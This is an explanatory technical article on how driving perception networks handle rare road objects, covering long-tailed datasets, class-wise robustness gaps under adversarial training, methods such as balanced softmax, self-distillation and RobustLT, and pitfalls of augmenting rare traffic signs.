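# Uneven robustness of driving perception systems across common and rare road scenes

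## What robustness means for a driving system, and why an average hides rare scenes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Its perception system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to locate lanes, interpret signs, detect nearby objects and people, and estimate their speed. Engineers build this system largely by training neural networks on road recordings labelled by people. These recordings contain huge numbers of cars and ordinary pedestrians but hardly any ambulances, wheelchairs or loose animals.

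Robustness is a perception network's ability to keep giving the right output when its input changes. The term means little unless we specify which changes and which objects. A network may handle image noise but fail when a sign has a sticker on it. It may also handle both changes on stop signs but neither on a type of sign that appeared only a dozen times in training. An average over a whole test set almost completely hides failures on rare objects, mostly because those objects make up so little of the average.

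### From sensor data to a driving decision

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of four stages. In the first, perception, networks detect and classify objects, mark the area where the car can drive, and estimate the position and velocity of the road users around it. For each object, a detector typically outputs a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The prediction stage then forecasts where the other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the detections and forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Many systems also use a detailed map prepared in advance, which supplies lane geometry and reduces how much the system must infer from sensor data.

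According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining detection and forecasting in one model, modular systems often pass only a few descriptors per object between these stages, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and have no practical way yet to stop errors from accumulating along the chain in real time. The planner cannot respond to an object that the detector misses, and it receives the wrong expectations about an object that is mislabelled. If the detector labels a person in a wheelchair as a shopping cart, for example, the system may well forecast no movement.

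In a perception failure, then, the system did not detect something that mattered, or gave it the wrong label. In a decision failure the system detected and labelled the thing correctly and handled it wrongly. An example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account of its software, helps to separate the two. A vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but the lanes are physically clear. A car that drives on because it never registered the burning vehicle has a perception failure. A car that registers the vehicle and the fire, finds the lane free and drives on has a decision failure. (A car that registers the vehicle but not the fire belongs with the perception failures, since the fire was what mattered.)

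Whether a failure came from perception or planning determines which repair can work. More training images of burning vehicles will not help if the planner already had the right information. An investigator usually needs the vehicle's logs to tell the two apart, because a bystander's video shows what the car did but not what its software had detected.

Newer designs make it harder to tell perception errors from decision errors. In an end-to-end system, engineers train the whole mapping from sensor data to driving path together, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that the source of an error is then often difficult to identify. Many current systems still keep intermediate outputs such as maps of occupied space, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, but count as end-to-end because training couples those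 outputs to the final path. Waymo describes a mixture of this sort, in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, a decoder turns both into forecasts, maps and paths, and a separate layer checks the path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that this differs less from Tesla's end-to-end approach than is commonly believed, citing a Waymo research model that goes straight from camera data to paths, objects and road elements. If a system outputs the objects it detects, an investigator can check them against the scene; otherwise, the investigator has to infer whether the error was in perception or decision.

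Guan and colleagues observe that in modular designs, perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector's score can fall by the same amount whether it misses a parked car behind a fence or a child at the kerb.

### How skewed road data is

Data is long-tailed when a few classes hold most of the examples and many classes hold very few. To measure the tail in driving data, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, had annotators inspect each of 423,798 frames from 11 established datasets for 90 rare classes, including donkeys, wheelchairs, firefighters and temporarily invalid signs. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image. A class counts as rare if it appears in very few frames of driving footage, even if it is common in daily life, as dogs and cats are.

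The benchmark's public training and validation sets contain 344,966 frames. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of them, or less than one frame in 1,300, and some appear in fewer than 50. Earlier collections of unusual road scenes make rare classes look more common than they are. Classes in CODA, a dataset of hand-picked corner cases, appear about a tenth as often as common classes in an ordinary driving dataset. The SearchAD classes are often another ten times rarer, because Embacher and colleagues did not select scenes beforehand.

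The same pattern appears within a single well-known dataset, nuScenes. *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, by Jesse Mostipak of Voxel51, which sells software for exploring image collections, reports the company's own count of the dataset's labels: 493,322 cars, 1,072 strollers and 49 ambulances. By those figures, the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is at least 10,000. More driving does not change the proportions, since a fleet that records twice as many ambulances also records twice as many cars.

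An alternative is to search existing footage for the missing examples, but this is difficult. The best method that Embacher and colleagues tried without further training reached a mean average precision of 14.27 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that it ranked every relevant image above every irrelevant one. This figure measures how well a general-purpose model finds images from a description, not how often a car's detector would miss the same objects.

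### Attack, degradation and the unfamiliar

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration may be an invisible change to a digital image or a sticker on a real sign. Weather and wear also degrade the input, through rain, glare, fog or a dirty lens. Sometimes the image is sharp but shows something that the training data barely contained. Mostipak's example is a cyclist carrying a ladder, in which only the combination is unusual.

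Robustness to one disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on a German dataset of 43 traffic sign classes and tested them on altered images. They counted an image as robust only if the network labelled it correctly for every tested strength and variant of a change. Both networks scored at least 93.9 per cent against random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness. With tiny, independent changes to the pixels, the network with 97.4 per cent ordinary accuracy was robust on about half the images, and the one with 99.0 per cent on virtually none. Both networks also did badly against stickers and brightness that varied across the sign.

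Robustness was lower when disturbances were combined. It was 94.7 per cent to shifting the image and 93.0 per cent to rescaling it, but 85.5 per cent to both together, and real cameras are often subject to several disturbances at once. Berghoff and colleagues had limited computing resources and expected carmakers' models to do better, so the figures are a poor guide to cars on the road today. The figures also combine all 43 classes of sign, so they don't show whether the less common signs fared worse.

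### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The main defence against deliberate attack is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

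The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the alteration that the attacker adds to the image, and $S$ is the set of alterations open to the attacker. Usually $S$ contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model's answer for the altered image is far from the correct label.
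- $D$ is the distribution that supplies images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that keep the average of those worst losses small. Neither can be solved exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the attack by starting from a random alteration, taking repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and returning to the nearest permitted alteration whenever a step left $S$. They then updated the model on the altered images as if these were ordinary ones. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, still classified 46 per cent of inputs correctly under the stated attack, a share known as robust accuracy.

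For road scenes, much depends on what the formula leaves out. A guarantee over small pixel changes does not extend to a rain-covered lens or an unknown junction, neither of which lies in the usual $S$. The average matters just as much. If one splits it by class, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\right] = \sum_c p_c R_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data and $R_c$ is the average worst-case loss within that class. A class with one per cent of the examples therefore carries a weight of 0.01. The maximum runs over alterations of an image and not over classes, so the formula guards against the worst attack and gives no special protection to the worst class. Adversarial training can even weaken rare classes while it strengthens common ones.

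### What the average conceals

Suppose a test set has 9,900 common signs and 100 rare ones. A classifier correctly identifies 9,801 of the common signs (99 per cent) and 40 of the rare ones (40 per cent). Its overall accuracy is 9,841 out of 10,000, or 98.4 per cent, which doesn't show that it fails on most of the rare signs.

If the common signs form one class and the rare signs another, the class-averaged score is the mean of 99 and 40, or 69.5 per cent, and the worst-class score is 40 per cent. The 59-point difference between the classes is the class-wise robustness gap if the accuracies were measured under attack or some other disturbance.

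Suppose retraining gets 50 more common signs right and 30 more rare signs wrong. Overall accuracy rises to 98.6 per cent, but the class average drops to about 54.8 per cent and accuracy on the worst class drops to 10 per cent. A team that chose between the two models by overall accuracy would pick the retrained one.

Class averages can also mislead when there are many classes. Suppose the 9,900 common signs belong to 33 classes and the 100 rare signs to ten classes of ten images each. With the original accuracies, the class average is 85.3 per cent, yet accuracy on one of the rare classes could be zero. The usual detection score, mAP, is also a class average, the mean of the average precision (AP) for each class. In an example Mostipak gives from images unrelated to driving, one detector did worse than another on several rare classes but had the higher mAP (0.396 against 0.381), because its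 gains on other classes outweighed these losses.

The worst-class score does not hide rare classes as an average does, but it is noisy when a class has few images. If a model gets 4 of 10 images right, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. If it gets 40 of 100 right, the interval runs from about 31 to 50 per cent. A benchmark with ten wheelchairs can reveal a complete failure on wheelchairs, but it is too small to show reliably whether a fix has helped.

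### Why a rare class scores badly

A model that scores low on a rare class sometimes needs more training examples, but not always. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. A rare object has too few similar examples in the training data, so more data should reduce the error. A hard object is far away, is mostly hidden, or returns only a few lidar points, so its sensor data are ambiguous however many similar cases the model has trained on.

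The Waymo researchers estimated how unusual each detected object was, sent the most unusual ones to human labellers, let software label the rest and retrained the detector. In one variant they looked for objects on which five detectors disagreed, and discarded those more than 50 metres away or with few lidar points, since disagreement about these probably reflected difficulty rather than rarity. Sending human labellers just 3 per cent of the remaining data, selected in this way, brought large gains, and the researchers report a 30.97 per cent improvement on rare objects over a conventional detector trained mostly on automatic labels. So at least part of the weakness came from a shortage of examples. Much of that shortage was within the single class "vehicle". The detector did much worse on unusually large or oddly shaped vehicles than on ordinary cars, which a per-class score would have hidden.

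Difficulty and rarity are easy to confuse because many rare objects are also small. In SearchAD, the median box in the category that includes hand trolleys, balls and traffic cones measures less than 28 by 28 pixels. When Embacher and colleagues tested one search model by object size, its score fell from 13.51 per cent on the largest third of objects to 1.45 per cent on the smallest third. These are search scores, but they show how much size alone can matter. A fair test of whether rarity causes the difficulty would compare rare and common objects of similar size at similar distances.

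Some classes have no score because the test set has no labels for them, so a detector loses no points for missing them. KITTI, a long-established driving dataset, has labels for eight classes, yet Embacher and colleagues found 47 of their 90 rare classes in its images. BDD100K has labels for 12 classes, and they found 80 of the 90 in its images. A detector may handle an unlabeled class well, but any weakness goes unmeasured until somebody labels the images or a car meets the object on the road.

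## Adversarial training when some classes have few examples

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. Researchers measured this before they studied long-tailed data, but it matters for rare classes too, because a class can be both rare and hard to recognise.

### Uneven robustness with equal class sizes

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy for each class on six image datasets, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy already varied between classes under ordinary training, and adversarial training usually widened the differences. On CIFAR-10, cats were much more vulnerable than the other classes. The weak classes were largely the same across network designs, and changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made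 little difference. Benz and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the images, and they conjecture that a class does badly when it shares many features with another class, as cats do with dogs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured the class-wise robustness gap on CIFAR-10. They trained one network ordinarily and another adversarially, then attacked both by changing each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image of every class. The adversarially trained network resisted it on about 66 per cent of cars but only about 17 per cent of cats, a gap of at least 48 points. Adversarial training also raised the error on unaltered images most for cats, from 11.3 to 34.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 3.5 to 6.4 per cent for ships.

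Xu and colleagues model two classes of equal size, one clustered tightly around its centre and the other loosely. The loose class is harder to classify because more of its members fall on the wrong side of the boundary. An ordinary classifier puts the boundary nearer the tight class, whose members are less spread out. An attacker can push every input some distance towards the opposite class, so training against attacks effectively moves the two centres closer together. In their model, the best boundary then lies nearer the loose class than the ordinary boundary did. On unaltered inputs, this shift reduces errors for the tight class and increases them for the loose class.

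Fair Robust Learning, a proposed remedy, minimises the overall robust error while requiring that no class's error exceed the average by more than a small fixed amount. It handles errors on unaltered images separately from the extra errors that an attack causes, because changing the weight of one would otherwise also change the other.

### How class frequency moves the boundary

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, kept two classes equally difficult and varied their sizes. In their model, each input is a list of $n$ numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for the common class or $-\eta$ for the rare class. The common class is $r$ times as frequent as the rare class, where $r$ is the imbalance ratio. An attacker may change each number by up to $\epsilon$, which is smaller than $\eta$.

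All $n$ numbers are equally informative, so the best classifier simply adds them up. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a score with variance 1, whose mean is $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ for the common class and $-\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ for the rare one. It remains to choose a boundary on this score. With equally frequent classes the boundary would lie at zero. When one class is more frequent, an input with a score of zero probably belongs to that class, and the boundary with the fewest errors overall shifts into the rare side by

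$$b_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}.$$

The attacker lowers every number of a common input by $\epsilon$ and raises every number of a rare input by $\epsilon$. This moves the mean scores to $\pm\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)$. Training against the attack therefore means solving the same problem with a smaller separation, and the shift becomes

$$b_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

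When the classes lie closer together, each input is weaker evidence of its class, so the best guess depends more on which class is more frequent. This moves the decision boundary further into the rare class.

Under attack, a boundary with shift $b$ produces the error rates

$$\text{rare class: } \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+b\right), \qquad \text{common class: } \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)-b\right),$$

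where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Since $b_{\text{adversarial}}$ exceeds $b_{\text{ordinary}}$ whenever $r$ is above 1, the rare class in this model is always less robust after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

With $n=16$, $\eta=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $r=50$, ordinary training shifts the boundary by $3.912/8 = 0.489$ and adversarial training shifts it by $3.912/4 = 0.978$. The mean score of the rare class under attack is $-2$, so its error rate is $\Phi(-1.511)$ with ordinary training and $\Phi(-1.022)$ with adversarial training. The third row of the table gives the result without the frequency term, with the boundary at zero.

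| Boundary | Rare-class error under attack | Common-class error under attack | Overall error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.54% | 0.64% | 0.76% |
| Adversarial training | 15.34% | 0.15% | 0.44% |
| No frequency term | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training removes about two-fifths of the errors overall but more than doubles the rare class's error rate.

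Treating the classes equally reduces errors on rare inputs but adds more errors on common ones. Among 50,000 common and 1,000 rare inputs, the adversarially trained classifier gets about 73 common and 153 rare ones wrong. Removing the frequency term to treat the classes equally changes these counts to about 1,138 and 23. With 130 fewer rare errors and roughly 1,065 more common ones, the equal boundary is preferable to the adversarial one only if an error on a rare input does more than about eight times as much harm as an error on a common one. It is the best possible boundary if the harm is 50 times as great, which is the imbalance ratio. For road signs, the relative harm depends on what the sign means to a driver and can't be inferred from class sizes.

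The effect grows with the imbalance. If $r$ is 10,000, about the ratio of cars to ambulances in nuScenes, and the other values stay the same, the rare class's error under attack is about 20 per cent after ordinary training and 62 per cent after adversarial training. These figures come from a two-class model with made-up values, so they are a poor guide to the failure rate of any real detector.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier is derived from the two exact distributions, so the damage comes entirely from the rare class's small weight in the average. A real network must also learn what a rare class looks like from only a few pictures.

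### Balanced softmax

Cho and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with training images removed so that class sizes fall steadily from largest to smallest. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest, trucks, has 100. Their attack took 20 small steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. After plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18 (a standard network of modest size) had a robust accuracy of 29.3 per cent overall and 1.0 per cent on trucks.

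A method called AT-BSL corrects for class size with balanced softmax. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, and ordinary softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. During training, balanced softmax first adds $\tau \log n_i$ to each score, where $n_i$ is the number of training images in the class and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The probability of the correct class $y$ becomes

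$$p_y = \frac{n_y^{\tau}\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\, e^{z_i}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p_y$.

Suppose that $\tau$ is 1 and that the network gives an attacked picture of a truck equal scores for "truck" and for the class with 5,000 images. Ignoring the other classes, ordinary softmax gives "truck" a probability of 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69. Balanced softmax gives it $100/5{,}100$, or about 2 per cent, and a loss of 3.93. Training therefore raises the truck score, which must exceed the other score by $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, to reach a probability of 50 per cent. For a picture from the large class with the same tied scores, the loss is only 0.02, so training changes the network very little. After training, the classifier drops the added term but keeps any lead the truck score has gained.

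The correction cancels the $\ln r$ that appears in the theorem, so in the two-class model it would move the boundary back to zero. On CIFAR-10-LT, AT-BSL reached a robust accuracy of 22.0 per cent on trucks and 35.9 per cent overall.

The overall figure rose here, whereas equal treatment increased the overall error in the worked example. The difference comes from the test data. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a gain on trucks counts as much as a gain on the largest class. If the test set had the same proportions as the training data, the overall figure could well have fallen.

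### Self-distillation from a balanced teacher

Balanced softmax changes how much each picture of a truck counts, but trucks were still far behind the average. Cho and colleagues' own method adds a second network as a teacher:

1. They build a balanced training set by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones. With their settings for CIFAR-10-LT, every class has 2,500 images, so each of the 100 trucks appears about 25 times.
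2. They train the teacher adversarially on this set for 30 epochs, or passes through the data.
3. They train a second network of the same design, the student, on the full long-tailed set for 100 epochs, with attacked images and the balanced softmax loss.
4. To that loss they add a penalty for any difference between the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the unaltered one. After training they need only the student.

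Self-distillation trains a student network on the outputs of a teacher network with the same design. The teacher was trained with trucks appearing as often as any other class, and the student learns from its outputs as well as from every image of the common classes.

The teacher performs poorly overall. On CIFAR-100-LT, a similar dataset with 100 classes and an imbalance ratio of 10, its robust accuracy was 14.9 per cent overall and 14.1 per cent on the ten rarest classes, compared with 18.0 and 12.4 per cent for AT-BSL. The student reached 22.4 and 17.9 per cent. Teachers trained on the long-tailed data with AT-BSL and similar methods performed better overall but produced weaker students. The extra computation used to train a teacher does not explain the student's gain, because doubling the training time of the competing methods did not improve their results.

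The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10-LT. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the network that had the highest accuracy under attack, and the last checkpoint is the version at the end of training.

| Method | Overall, best checkpoint | Trucks, best checkpoint | Trucks, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 29.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| AWP | 32.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
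| AT-BSL | 35.9 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| REAT | 36.0 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| RoBal | 35.3 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
| Self-distillation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

AWP, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, was designed for balanced data. It beat plain adversarial training by three points overall, but the number of trucks classified correctly under attack fell from ten in 1,000 to two. RoBal, from 2021, combines balanced softmax with wider margins for rare classes, and REAT uses class weights when generating attacks. RoBal scored slightly lower than AT-BSL overall but 11 points higher on trucks.

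Self-distillation's improvement over earlier work depends on the checkpoint. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points on the rare class, which is the lead over RoBal at the end of training. At the best checkpoint, the lead is 3.8 points. Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training, so a team that monitors robust accuracy would stop earlier, and the smaller figure is probably the better guide. Self-distillation kept its robustness well on ResNet-18 but not on a larger network, where its score on trucks dropped from 33.7 per cent at the best checkpoint to 12.7 per cent at the last.

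The truck figures also come only from the 20-step attack. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, RoBal's overall score fell from 35.3 to 28.8 per cent and self-distillation's from 38.9 to 34.3 per cent. Truck scores would presumably fall too, perhaps more for RoBal.

Training on randomly altered images, a simpler method, accounts for part of self-distillation's advantage. On the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, self-distillation led AT-BSL by 5.5 percentage points. When Cho and colleagues trained both methods on images altered with RandAugment, the lead shrank to 0.4 points (17.2 against 16.8 per cent). With AutoAugment, it was 1.6 points.

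### Equalising losses, attacks and margins

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, object that balanced softmax identifies weak classes by their size alone. In their tests it also did badly on cats (class 3 of CIFAR-10), which had plenty of images and which Benz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found weak on balanced data. TAET begins with 40 epochs of ordinary training, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that gives more weight to classes the network does badly on, whatever their size. The loss has three parts. The first is the average of the class losses, so that each class counts equally. The second penalises classes whose loss is far from that average, and the third puts additional weight on the classes with the largest losses.

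At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET had a robust accuracy of 27 per cent on trucks, compared with 19 per cent for AT-BSL and 10 per cent for plain adversarial training. The reported percentages are consistent with a long-tailed test set that had only 100 trucks. If so, TAET's lead over AT-BSL was eight trucks and could be chance. But ships, horses and frogs gained between 8 and 15 points, which makes a real improvement more likely, although dogs gained less than one. Wang and colleagues compared the methods only at the end of training, but they found that AT-BSL's robustness peaked at around epoch 25 of 100. TAET's lead might have been smaller with early stopping.

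Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, change the strength of the training attack. Their method, RobustLT, allows larger alterations to images of rare classes and smaller ones to images of common classes. To classify a strongly altered truck correctly, the network has to extend the region it assigns to trucks, and this pushes the boundary back towards the common classes. The permitted alteration for class $y$ is

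$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\ln K}\right]},$$

where $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, $\alpha$ sets how uneven the attacks are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training images. The average alteration stays at $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives the largest class about 4/255 and the smallest about 16/255. Zhang and colleagues also raise the strength gradually from zero early in training, so that the attacks do not change too abruptly while the network is still changing fast. Too large an $\alpha$ reduced robustness in their tests.

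On CIFAR-100-LT, RobustLT raised plain adversarial training's score on rare classes from 13.3 to 16.3 per cent and AT-BSL's from 18.8 to 23.3 per cent. "Rare" is defined broadly here, as the 80 per cent of classes with the fewest images, so these figures are not comparable with Cho and colleagues' results for the rarest ten. In the same experiments, TAET on its own scored 13.2 per cent, no better than plain adversarial training.

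Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, trace the weakness to the network's internal features. They argue that when the network has few trucks to learn from, a training attack can push an image towards features that no real truck has, and the network then becomes robust in the wrong region. Their method, MCAT, first trains a small generator for each class to reproduce that class's typical features. It then penalises the training attack for moving an image's features away from the typical ones. A second term pushes the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, so that the common classes do not crowd out the rare ones.

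On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, MCAT had 20.0 per cent accuracy on rare classes under AutoAttack, compared with 16.1 per cent for self-distillation and 11.2 per cent for plain adversarial training. Adding only the constraint on the attack to a baseline of 12.1 per cent raised accuracy to 15.8 per cent, and adding only the even spacing raised it to 14.9 per cent, so both seem to contribute.

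MCAT's overall scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. In its table for CIFAR-100-LT, plain adversarial training has 55.3 per cent ordinary accuracy, but only 39.8 per cent when averaged over classes. The two figures would be equal if every class had the same number of test examples, so common classes probably dominate the test set. One of the paper's two theorems also has a gap. It states that well-separated weight vectors protect every correctly classified input against small attacks, but an input whose features lie almost midway between two classes has hardly any margin. A corollary that ties the protection to each input's actual margin avoids this problem.

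*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGRm, a method that also tracks which classes the network confuses. A low score for trucks could mean that the network takes attacked trucks for cars or for aeroplanes. At intervals during training, CGRm attacks part of the training set and counts the wrong labels each class receives. It gives more weight to classes with low robust accuracy. It then finds classes whose images are often mistaken for a frequent class with similar features, and widens the margin only between the two classes in each such pair. CGRm also uses RobustLT's uneven attacks and a correction for class size, so its results do not measure the new idea alone.

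Zhao and colleagues tested six of the approaches under a common protocol, so their results can be compared more fairly than figures from separate papers. The table gives each approach's robust accuracy on rare classes in per cent. Their rare group must be broad too, since plain adversarial training scores 13 per cent on it.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny-ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
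| Plain adversarial training | 13.19 | 13.34 | 7.25 |
| Plain, with RobustLT | 18.60 | 16.01 | 10.08 |
| AT-BSL | 22.75 | 17.10 | 11.41 |
| TAET | 26.12 | 15.94 | 10.29 |
| RoBal | 26.71 | 18.10 | 11.56 |
| Plain, with CGRm | 27.93 | 18.19 | 11.83 |

Every method beats plain adversarial training. The newest one leads RoBal, which is five years older, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10-LT, 0.1 on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet-LT. TAET is close to the top on the first dataset and behind AT-BSL on the other two. Self-distillation and MCAT are not among the six, so their claims to a larger lead are supported only by comparisons in their own papers. Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting for class size in some way, and the evidence that one refinement is better than another is much weaker.

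### How far the results reach

These experiments are good evidence that plain adversarial training leaves rare classes with little protection, but there is weaker evidence that it leaves them less robust than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10-LT at several imbalance ratios and found the ordinary network more robust on the rare class, but under an attack of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual strength. At 8/255, an ordinary network has almost no robustness. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified every image at that strength, while their network with plain adversarial training classified one truck in a hundred correctly.

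Even the result at 2/255 may overstate the effect. The theorem assumes that the training and test attacks have the same strength. If Cho and colleagues trained this network at their usual 8/255, its boundary would have moved further into the rare class than it would have at 2/255.

For everyday driving, accuracy on unaltered images probably matters more than accuracy under attack, since a car encounters far more ordinary signs than attacked ones. Plain adversarial training also did badly on unaltered images, correctly classifying only 12.7 per cent of trucks in CIFAR-10-LT, compared with 63.2 per cent for AT-BSL and 73.8 per cent for self-distillation. A driving system trained with the plain method on long-tailed data could therefore misclassify rare objects even when no one is attacking it.

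None of the datasets shows road scenes. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels and contain one object each, whereas a detector in a car must first find the object. The experimenters made classes rare by deleting images, which is good experimental practice because it reduces the number of examples without making the objects smaller or stranger. On the road, however, many rare objects are also small or oddly shaped, and correcting for class size does not solve those problems. Robustness on real traffic sign datasets needs to be tested separately.

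One of Wang and colleagues' datasets, DermaMNIST, was naturally imbalanced. It contains 10,015 images of skin conditions in seven classes, with an imbalance ratio of about 59. On DermaMNIST, TAET beat AT-BSL in class-averaged robust accuracy by 1.4 points under the 20-step attack and 0.7 under AutoAttack, compared with 8.3 and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 10. Results for the two rarest skin conditions varied widely with every method. A single medical dataset can't show what would happen with road data, but it is a reason to expect smaller gains when the imbalance is natural rather than artificial.

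These methods also work less well as the imbalance grows. On the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, self-distillation had a robust accuracy of 20.9 per cent at an imbalance ratio of 5, 17.6 per cent at 10, 13.3 per cent at 20 and 5.2 per cent at 50, where the smallest class has about ten training images. It was still the best of the four methods compared. The highest ratio that Wang, Zhang or Xian and their colleagues report is 100, and the ratio of cars to ambulances in nuScenes is about 100 times that.

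## Rare traffic signs and data augmentation

Traffic sign datasets are collected on real roads, so some of their classes are naturally rare, whereas researchers made CIFAR long-tailed by deleting images. Unlike most rare objects, signs have official designs, so engineers can create pictures of signs that their cameras have never recorded. Much of the work on rare signs uses data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered, pasted-in or synthetic examples.

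### Which signs the benchmarks cover

GTSRB, the German benchmark that Berghoff and colleagues used, has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. The average is about 912 training images per class, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Attribution Regularization* that the classes are highly imbalanced. They trained an ordinary network that classified 98.57 per cent of the test images correctly, leaving about 181 errors. A network with that accuracy could still misclassify every image in a class with 100 test images.

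The choice of classes is a bigger limitation, since signs outside the 43 have no score at all.

*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) introduced a dataset of 100,000 street-level images from around the world, covering more than 300 classes of sign. Annotators labelled 52,000 of the images fully and the rest partially. National variants of a sign count as separate classes, so a sign that drivers in one country see every day can be rare in the dataset.

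Later users of the dataset report different totals. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021) cut the signs out of the images and discarded those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, leaving 59,150 signs in 313 classes. The 25 rarest classes had between 7 and 54 images each. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *VISAT*, a robustness benchmark, from the same dataset, with 302,829 signs in 401 classes. They divided the signs at random into training, validation and test sets, and repeated the draw until every class had at least one image in each set. A class with only one test image can have a measured accuracy of either 0 or 100 per cent.

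### Mirrored signs and other altered images

The easiest kind of augmentation alters images already in the dataset by cropping, rotating, recolouring or mirroring them, and keeps their original labels. This helps only if the altered image still shows the same sign.

A mirrored no-entry sign still looks like a no-entry sign. A mirrored stop sign has backwards lettering that no camera will record on the road, so training on it wastes time. A mirrored keep-left sign looks exactly like a keep-right sign but is still labelled "keep left" in the training set.

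Suppose a training set has 900 keep-right signs and 100 keep-left signs, and the software mirrors half of each without changing the labels. Now 500 pictures look like keep-left signs and 500 look like keep-right signs, and in each group 450 are labeled "keep right" and 50 are labeled "keep left". A network that fits these labels as well as it can will answer "keep right" every time, which is correct for every keep-right sign but wrong for every keep-left sign.

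In this example, accuracy on the rare class falls to zero while accuracy on the common class is unchanged. If the two classes make up 1,000 of 40,000 test images in the same proportions, the 100 new errors lower overall accuracy by 0.25 percentage points. Mirroring could easily gain more than that on symmetrical signs, and a team that looked only at overall accuracy would then keep it.

The remedy is to change the label when mirroring an image. Mirroring all 900 keep-right signs and relabelling them as keep-left gives the rare keep-left class 900 extra examples. This works for any pair of signs that are mirror images, such as left and right bends, but not for signs with text.

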